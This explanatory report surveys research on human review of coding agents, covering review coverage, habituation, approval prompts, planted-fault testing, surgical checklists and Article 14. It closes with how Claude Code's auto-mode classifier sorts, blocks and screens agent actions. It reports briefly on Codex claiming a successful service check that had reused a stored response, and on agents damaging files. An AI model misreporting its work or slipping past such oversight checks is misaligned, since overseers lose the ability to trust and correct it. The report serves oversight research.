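A search of recent research found no experiment that planted faults in agent-written code, or in plans for software, and counted how many working developers caught. Such an experiment should be easy to run on pull requests, the most familiar milestone in software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), on AI-written pull requests, still lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers as future work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests reviewers on plausible but wrong code changes, but the reviewers are AI models.

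Researchers have measured whether a review happens at all, rather than how often it catches something wrong. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated pull requests on GitHub with human-written ones in the same repositories. Most of the AI-generated ones got no review, and the reviews that did happen came largely from AI agents. People who took part were often steering the agent rather than independently judging its work.

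*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more human involvement. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Among operators who run fleets of agents, the review rate dropped below 30%. The two studies probably disagree because traceable AI use can include code that a developer wrote with some help, while Duma and colleagues looked at pull requests that an AI had generated.

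Neither study gives a catch rate, because a formal review may consist of one click, but coverage limits the share of faulty pull requests that reviewers can stop. If people review 72% of pull requests, and faults are equally common in the rest, they can stop at most 72% of the faulty ones. If they caught 60% of the faulty ones they reviewed, they would stop about 43% of the total. Requiring approval on a protected branch can raise coverage to 100%, but the catch rate might then fall because the same reviewers would have more to read.

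## What happens to review as approvals pile up?

An engineer who reviews one plan a day has time to read it properly. If she supervises a dozen agents, requests arrive all day and nearly all of them deserve approval. Her scrutiny may then decline for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Extra time, for example, won't help a reviewer who no longer notices what a prompt says.

### Why scrutiny declines

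Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite research that found people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. If habituation is the cause, the engineer will skim her fiftieth similar prompt even when she isn't busy, but pay attention again when a prompt looks different. The paid testers who refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session may have become habituated, or they may just have been tired.

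Automation bias can affect even a reviewer's first approval. The engineer could believe an agent's first claim that a migration is safe, despite a failed test on the same screen. If automation bias is at work, reviewers will be more lenient with an agent's claims than with a colleague's from the start, and the bias should weaken when they have to answer for the decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

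Reviewers may also miss faults because faults are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching images for an object miss it more often when it seldom appears. If code review works the same way, an agent's remaining errors become harder to catch as it improves, even for a diligent reviewer with a short queue. Rarity may be one reason the paid testers caught less than Yan's participants did.

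Finally, a reviewer may not have enough time. In that case, her reviews of colleagues' code should suffer too, and all her reviews should improve when the queue gets shorter.

### Twelve agents and one reviewer

Suppose twelve agents each reach four milestones a day, and the engineer needs 15 minutes to review each milestone properly. She then has 48 reviews a day, or 12 hours of work. If she does nothing else in an 8-hour day, she can give each review 10 minutes. If meetings and her own work take half the day, she can give each one only 5 minutes.

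If she insists on 15 minutes per review, she finishes 32 reviews a day and leaves 16. With non-blocking checkpoints, the agents keep working, and 80 reviews are waiting after five days. With blocking checkpoints, the agents wait for her, and twelve agents do the work of eight. Both outcomes put pressure on her to approve faster.

Rushing through all the work can catch more faults than reviewing only part of it carefully. If faults are spread evenly and a reviewer catches 60% of them in a 15-minute review, reviewing two thirds of the work catches 40% of all faults. In the same total time, she could review everything at 10 minutes per review. She would catch more faults that way if her catch rate stayed above 40%, and fewer if it dropped below that.

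Ten minutes is also short for the amount of material. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user prompt led to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that output once at 240 words a minute would take the whole 10 minutes, and a milestone may come after several prompts. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, so a pull request can contain many choices the engineer hasn't seen before.

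One company shows what can happen when output outgrows review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. (The lead author, Hao He, is not the He who studied plan reviews.)

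| Measure | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

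The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This is the pattern to expect if reviewers lack time for more detailed reviews and simply approve the extra pull requests. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, though, since a careful reader may have nothing to add.

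The company didn't get faster at detailed review either. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge. Overall delays fell mainly because more changes skipped detailed review.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He et al. describe as essentially flat. But the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, which one wouldn't expect if reviewers were approving everything. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring about sudden breakdowns, but a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change. The revert rate therefore leaves out faults that nobody has found, faults that developers repair with a new change, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The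 number of bug-fix pull requests grew faster than the total, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether they repaired old defects or new ones.

The study offers little sign of automation bias. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review. The labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion. The company didn't assign the label at random, so these changes may have differed in other ways.

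Evidence from open-source projects also suggests that heavier workloads reduce review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with traceable AI use and to 46% on changes without it. Trust in agents wouldn't explain the drop on human code, but a larger workload would, and regular contributors' median code output had risen by 183%. However, some of the supposedly human code probably included undetected AI work, and wordier code lowers comments per line even if reviewers read just as closely.

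### Do reviewers become more lenient with agents?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a difference between reviews of human and agent code, whereas a shortage of time should affect both alike. They used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, over about seven months in 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

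As people did more reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first tenth and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Even in the last tenth, most reviews were comments without a verdict, so reviewers weren't automatically approving everything.

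Reviewers also wrote 28% fewer words of comment per review and 22% fewer comments. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Justified trust: reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good.
- Workload: a growing backlog made reviewers slower to respond and, in the end, readier to approve.
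- Habituation: after many good experiences, reviewers inspected the code less without deciding to.

They favour habituation as the explanation, with workload adding to it. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely as before.

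That argument is weak because comments mainly record objections, not how much someone read. If the agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would find less to object to, so she would approve more and comment less.

The other checks make some explanations less likely but don't identify the cause. Changes didn't get smaller over the period, so easier reviews are an unlikely explanation. In the same projects, approvals of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agent pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. But better agents would produce the same pattern, and all four agents the study compared received updates that year.

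Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that the rise followed experience. The two are hard to separate because they advance together, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews.

In September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalyzed the data from the same 400 reviewers. It confirmed the rise in approvals, but reusing the data means this isn't an independent replication. It also examined whether comments become vaguer as reviewers lose focus, which could give a team early warning.

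Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but the comments themselves changed little. The researchers measured 10,104 comments for variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, and whether the comment called for action. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

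A comparison using a language model showed that the meaning of people's later comments differed from that of their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. But different reviewers changed in different directions, and moving to another part of a project could have the same effect. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so vague comments would be a poor early warning.

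The steady wording is evidence against the idea that tired reviewers write vague comments, but it doesn't rule out that they leave no comments at all, because the analysis covers only written comments.

### Prompts that no longer appear

Approval rates also leave out actions that users no longer approve one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Everyone in this comparison had signed up within the previous five months, so those with 750 sessions were very heavy users who may have been more trusting from the start.

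Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring, but people who approve every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the rise would happen even if nobody watched more closely. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that 32% share holds for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

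By June 2026, many users had chosen to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had bypassed all prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

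An engineer who is tired of approving test scripts might let the agent run any Python command without approval. The same rule would let the agent run a Python script that starts the production migration. Her one decision, perhaps made months ago, now covers commands she has never seen. Anthropic says that the harness sets such broad rules aside in auto mode.

People give several reasons for paying less attention. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after a while of repeated requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code and only tested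 it afterwards.

Nearly a third of respondents (31.8%) also said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Most said they check risky requests more carefully, including requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and unexpected requests (63.6%). This is sensible, but it works only if they recognise the risk. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and some were probably less careful than they said.

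Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. Some proposed permission systems learn to predict a user's choices from past ones. If the engineer approved 40 migrations on the test database because she was in a hurry, such a system could infer that she no longer wants to be asked about migrations.

### Tired reviewers or justified trust?

Some of the decline in supervision probably reflects better agents, which need less intervention. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

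But better agents don't explain why reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on human code, or why practitioners describe approving work they haven't read. For pull requests, the best-supported explanation is a shortage of time, since the number of detailed reviews per person stayed flat while the load doubled. For permission prompts, habituation is at least as likely as a shortage of time, because each prompt takes only seconds to read and people report that familiarity makes them less careful.

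Approval rates don't show whether scrutiny has fallen or the work has improved. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 100 changes a month and never rejects a sound one. If the share of faulty changes she catches falls from 60% to 40%, her approval rate rises whether the agent stays the same or improves.

| Period | Faulty changes | Refused | Approved | Faults let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
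| First month | 10 | 6 | 94 | 4 |
| Later, same agent | 10 | 4 | 96 | 6 |
| Later, better agent | 5 | 2 | 98 | 3 |

Approvals rise in both later cases, and they rise more in the one where fewer faults get through. The catch rate falls to the same level in both, so it doesn't settle the question either. A team needs to know how many faulty changes reach the reviewer and how many of those she approves.

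Yu and colleagues say that post-merge defect rates would be the cleanest test, but AIDev doesn't include them. Defects also take time to surface, so a team would learn sooner from the random sample of approvals it re-examines to estimate its error rate.

A team could vary the review conditions to learn why scrutiny fell. If reviewers lack time, those randomly assigned a lighter load should catch more problems within days. If they have learned to trust one agent, they should become more careful when an unfamiliar agent replaces it. If they have become habituated to the form of the request, their scrutiny should stay low after that change as long as the prompts look the same.

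The team can do a rougher check with its existing records. An agent that runs on the same model all day doesn't improve between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., so if the approval rate for similar changes rises over those hours, or whenever the queue is long, the reviewer is the more likely cause. The changes have to be similar because the reviewer may save the easy ones for the end of the day.

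## What makes an approval more than a formality?

A reviewer can reject a bad database migration only if the material she receives shows the fault, she looks closely enough to find it, and she is free to delay the release. Teams have remedies for when any of these conditions isn't met, but researchers have tested only some of these remedies, mostly on much simpler tasks.

### What the reviewer sees

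Agents usually give the reviewer a record of their steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested how well people find errors with such a record. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once with the ordinary display, which lists every action along with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. Participants called the record long and repetitive. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed skip an agent's displayed reasoning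 for the same reason.

The second study tried three shorter displays of finished work.

| Display | Wrong answers that people caught | Right answers that people accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the participants' explanations are consistent with the numbers. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart shows little except the process. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them.

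For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every entry to the evidence in the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the old display. Half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from people accepting two right answers that had been rejected with the old display. The new display therefore didn't help people find errors in this sample, though a study of 12 people could have missed a real effect.

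The interface made people faster and more confident. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds instead of 271. When they missed one, their confidence in the wrong answer averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 before. The green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the entries by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

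For the database move, a list of requirements still works well because the engineer can read it quickly. But the check marks should come from a test that the agent doesn't control. "Opted-out customers preserved" should be checked off only after the build server has counted those customers in both databases.

### Choices that the agent didn't mention

A list can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can find such choices in an agent's work and point a person to the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 cases:

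- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted conditions from a program's specification. The monitor, a model that examines the work, has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't settle.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program so that the code no longer matched its specification, but all the existing tests still passed.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only the record up to that objection and has to identify the choice that the user should have checked.

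The real sessions were hard for all eight models. The best score for describing the right choice was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions. Both results were achieved with a method that groups the record into requests, actions and responses before the monitor reads it. Averaged over the eight models, this method raised the share of sessions with correct evidence from about 51% to 56%.

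Long records made the task harder. When three of the models read the raw record, their average share fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The new method added about 11 percentage points in the longest third. A day-long migration would produce a long record, so a short list of assumptions wouldn't prove to the engineer that the agent made few.

Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks. In one, Codex reported a successful check of a connection to an outside service, but the check had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed this only with the added review. The researchers chose the five cases to illustrate the method, and they didn't test whether human reviewers make better decisions with its output. The benchmark therefore supports using a monitor to suggest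 questions, but provides little evidence of how people would answer them.

### Commands and their effects

A reviewer may also see exactly what the agent wants to run and still not know what will happen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. User approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without individual approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

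One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, a routine command for installing software. The prompt shows the script's name, but approval covers everything inside it. A careful reviewer would have to open the script and perhaps the programs it calls. The 31 reports don't show how often uninformative prompts cause harm in ordinary use, because people post about accidents and rarely about uneventful days.

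Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects instead. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's files. It puts the agent's changes in a holding area, where the agent can inspect and undo them. The user then reviews which files the agent added, changed or deleted before making the changes permanent. Reading a password can't be undone, so the system prompts the user about sensitive files before the agent opens them.

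In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the system, and users had fewer prompts to answer. The tests show that users get the chance to reject a change, but they don't measure whether users would spot a bad one in a long list.

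YoloFS can't hold back changes to a database on another machine. The engineer can get similar information from a rehearsal on a copy of the database, with record counts from before and after. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) similarly proposes that agents choose review material to suit the task. For a data-processing program, this might be a summary of how it treated missing values. She will also need the harness's log because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, some actions leave no trace in the code.

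A rehearsal takes machine time and an up-to-date copy of customers' data, which the team then has to protect. This is usually worth it for a production migration, but reviewers can judge a change to an alert's wording from the code alone.

### What the reviewer has to do

Reviewers can still skim good material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents also wears down the skills that supervision requires. It builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to take over. An engineer who hasn't written a migration for a year may no longer know where migrations usually go wrong.

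Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals make the reviewer think before she can approve. She could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes steps, the harness could ask her what she is assuming, or what evidence would change her mind. She should also regularly do the underlying work without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues don't test these proposals, but other researchers have tested some similar ones.

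*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied cognitive forcing, designing a decision so that people have to think about it analytically. In the study, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice at once with an explanation. Others had one of three forcing designs: they chose an answer before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to request it. A comparison group had no AI.

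| When the advice was wrong | Advice with explanation | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing helped on meals where the advice was wrong, but almost half of the answers still followed that advice, and people did much better on these meals with no advice at all. Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference (57% correct, compared with 56% for plain explanations). People also found the forcing designs more complex. On some measures, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

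The result with wrong advice matters more to a reviewer than the average, because a checkpoint exists to catch the agent's mistakes. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. But deciding first has another advantage. If, before opening the agent's report, the engineer lists what must be true after the migration, the build server can test her list instead of the agent's. Three lines may be enough, since she doesn't have to plan the whole migration.

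The case for asking reviewers to write down their reasons is weaker. None of Buçinca's designs did this, and the questions about plans that Ghosh and colleagues tested brought no reliable benefit. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful than the questions about assumptions, but the "what if" questions did worse in the direct comparison. A team therefore can't choose a review form by asking reviewers which one they like.

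A written reason leaves a record for a later audit. But if each one takes two minutes, the reviewer with 48 reviews a day would spend more than an hour and a half writing them, and would probably start pasting the same sentence. It makes more sense to ask for reasons only before steps such as the production migration.

Some evidence supports the worry about lost skills. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which people with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Neither result proves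 that practice without an agent would restore the skill. But writing one small migration a month herself would take the engineer only a few hours, and she would at least learn whether she could still do it.

### How the organisation can keep review honest

A single reviewer can't change their workload or a bonus scheme that rewards fast approval. The most familiar remedy is to submit smaller code changes for review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a study by Lyu and colleagues in which one practitioner said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines before coding agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 after. Nobody can read that much code carefully in a week while also doing another job.

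If the agent splits the same 20,000 lines into 100 pull requests, however, the reviewer has just as much to read, and each request adds a fixed amount of work. Splitting helps when she can judge and undo each part separately. It can also hide faults that only show up when the parts are read together, such as when one change removes an opt-out field that another was supposed to replace. When there are too many lines to review, the remedy is to limit how much the agents submit, which means accepting less output from them.

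Planting faults in the work under review tests whether reviewers catch them. Airports use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then records whether the screener reports them. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with agents' work, and suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted fault could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If reviewers miss faults partly because faults are rare, planted ones might also keep them alert, but this is untested for code review.

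The method behind SilentSwap would suit a software team that wants to test its reviewers with planted faults. Someone changes one behaviour so that the existing tests still pass, then writes a new test that fails only with the change. This makes the fault realistic and easy to identify afterwards. The harness must reveal the fault as soon as the reviewer decides, and must never let it reach the main code. For a production migration, the team should plant the fault in a practice request whose approve button runs nothing.

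A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch problems. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from 39% to 78%. With 60 caught out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. A team should therefore pool its results over several months instead of grading individuals on two or three faults. Reviewing planted faults also takes reviewers' time, about five hours for 20 reviews of 15 minutes each.

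In the example with 12 agents, a second review of everything would raise the daily work from 12 hours to 24. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of faults would together catch 84% if they worked independently and their misses were unrelated, but people tend to miss the same hard cases. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first one missed, the total is 72%. She may also be less careful if she can see that a colleague has already approved. For the few steps that justify the extra time, both reviewers should decide before either sees the other's answer, and one refusal should be enough to stop the work.

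The reviewer must also be able to refuse without penalty. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies remove output targets that discourage scrutiny and not let anyone who benefits from an approval give it. If the engineer's manager has promised customers the new service for Monday, a refusal on Friday afternoon will be hard, even if the written policy allows it. Spatola likewise argues that public officials' right to override a system has to work in practice. No experiment here measures how much this freedom raises the catch rate. It will also delay some releases, including a few that the reviewer was wrong to refuse.

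The team should track catch rates instead of counting approvals. A monthly report could give the share of planted faults that reviewers caught, the share of sound changes they refused, and the results of rechecking a random sample of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are useful warnings but poor targets, because a reviewer can leave a page open for ten minutes without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking them is also workplace surveillance. A company could later use the data to judge performance, and reporting results for the team as a whole would reduce that risk.

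### The surgical checklist

Surgery has the best-measured example of pausing at milestones. Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that the share of patients with any complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47%. If a short pause could have the same effect everywhere, few other safety measures would be as effective.

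Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied the surgical checklist's introduction in Ontario, comparing 109,341 patients before it with 106,360 after, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths fell by only 8.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Other results vary widely. The same paper links a heart-surgery checklist at one teaching hospital to a 62% fall in deaths. It also cites an Australian study that found a 23.3% fall, and an Italian one that found a 27% fall within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30 days.

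One explanation is that hospitals adopted the checklist without really using it. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* notes that the UK and Canada made checklists mandatory after the first study, and reports that the teams it observed often didn't fully use them. Hospitals may also take more care in a closely watched trial than when following an order.

Training is another possible explanation, but not a complete one. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including a British one that trained staff with a video and group sessions. It found no significant change in deaths or complications, but its 965 patients were too few to detect a modest change in deaths. An American study added team training and coaching. Deaths didn't fall, although infections after colorectal surgery dropped from 24.1% to 11.5%.

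Both Haynes and Urbach compared an earlier period with a later one, so anything else that changed in the hospitals could have added to the apparent effect or hidden it. We therefore can't tell from the two results how much of the difference between them came from the way teams used the checklist.

The comparison with software also has limits. Many items on a surgical checklist are facts that someone in the room can confirm, such as the patient's identity, but it is harder for an engineer to judge whether a plan is sound. The evidence from surgery therefore supports a checkpoint with specific, checkable items more than one where the reviewer gives a general opinion. It also suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from requiring a completed form for every migration unless it also finds out how people complete it.

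### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duties, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

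The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose. High-risk systems include those for listed uses such as hiring, education, access to credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

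An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties would almost certainly not cover the agent that moves the notification database, but they would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, which is one of the listed uses.

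Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A provider could offer a clear display and a working stop button, and the people using them might still approve nearly everything. The article does include a duty to stay aware of automation bias, which can lead to such approvals, but a company that wants to know whether its overseers catch errors will have to measure how often they do.

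### A review sheet for the production migration

The sheet below applies these findings to the database move. The entries are invented, and nobody has tested this form. The engineer writes the first row when she approves the plan, before the agent has produced anything that could influence her. The build server then checks her conditions on a rehearsal copy of the database and reports the results as counts.

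| Item | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true afterwards | Engineer, in advance | Every record arrives once. Everyone who opted out stays opted out. The move itself sends no alerts. |
| Command and version | Harness | `migrate --target production`, code version 4c1e |
| Customer records in the rehearsal | Build server | Old database 412,380; new database 412,380 |
| Opted-out customers in the rehearsal | Build server | Old database 31,204; new database 30,911 |
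| Alerts sent in the rehearsal | Build server | 0 |
| Assumptions | Agent, plus a separate monitor | A blank preference means that the customer wants alerts |
| Still unknown | Agent, plus a separate monitor | Whether the neighbouring team's reports work with the new tables |
| Actions outside the plan | Harness log | Read one extra configuration file; used no new credentials |
| If it goes wrong | Engineer | Restoring the backup takes 40 minutes and loses later changes. Nobody can recall alerts already sent. |
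| Second reviewer's decision | Colleague, separately | Refuse until someone explains the opt-out counts |
| Engineer's decision and reason | Engineer | Refuse: 293 opt-outs are missing, probably because of the rule for blank preferences |

The tests passed and the record count matches, so a sheet with only those two facts would have looked fine. After the refusal, the agent corrects the rule for blank preferences and repeats the rehearsal. The engineer also asks the neighbouring team to try its reports on the copy. She then gets a new sheet for the changed code.

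## Which decisions can an automated reviewer take over?

The engineer can prepare a review sheet for the production migration, but not for each of the several hundred commands that lead up to it. In 2026 it became common to have software review routine actions and leave milestones and exceptions to people. OpenAI runs its coding agent Codex this way, letting low-risk everyday actions go ahead and stopping higher-risk ones for review.

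The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves commands on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for teams. It became the default on most plans in August, and in late October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By late November, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

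### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode has three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as one named test command.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without review, because the engineer can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

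In the database move, the agent could rewrite all 200 queries without involving the classifier, but the classifier would review the command `migrate --target production`. By default, the classifier blocks production migrations. It also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own pull requests.

The engineer can lift such a block by telling the agent that it may run the migration. According to Anthropic, she has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers only that action. She can also add a restriction, such as "wait until I review before deploying", which holds until she withdraws it, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

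The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block if in doubt gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs only occasionally.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user. In March, Anthropic's harness ended unattended runs at that point. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a team that wants the whole job to stop has to arrange that itself.

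### What the classifier receives

The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and now also the project's standing instructions to the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. A separate check scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

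Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when the inputs included the agent's messages and tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 417, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent got that number from a query or made it up.

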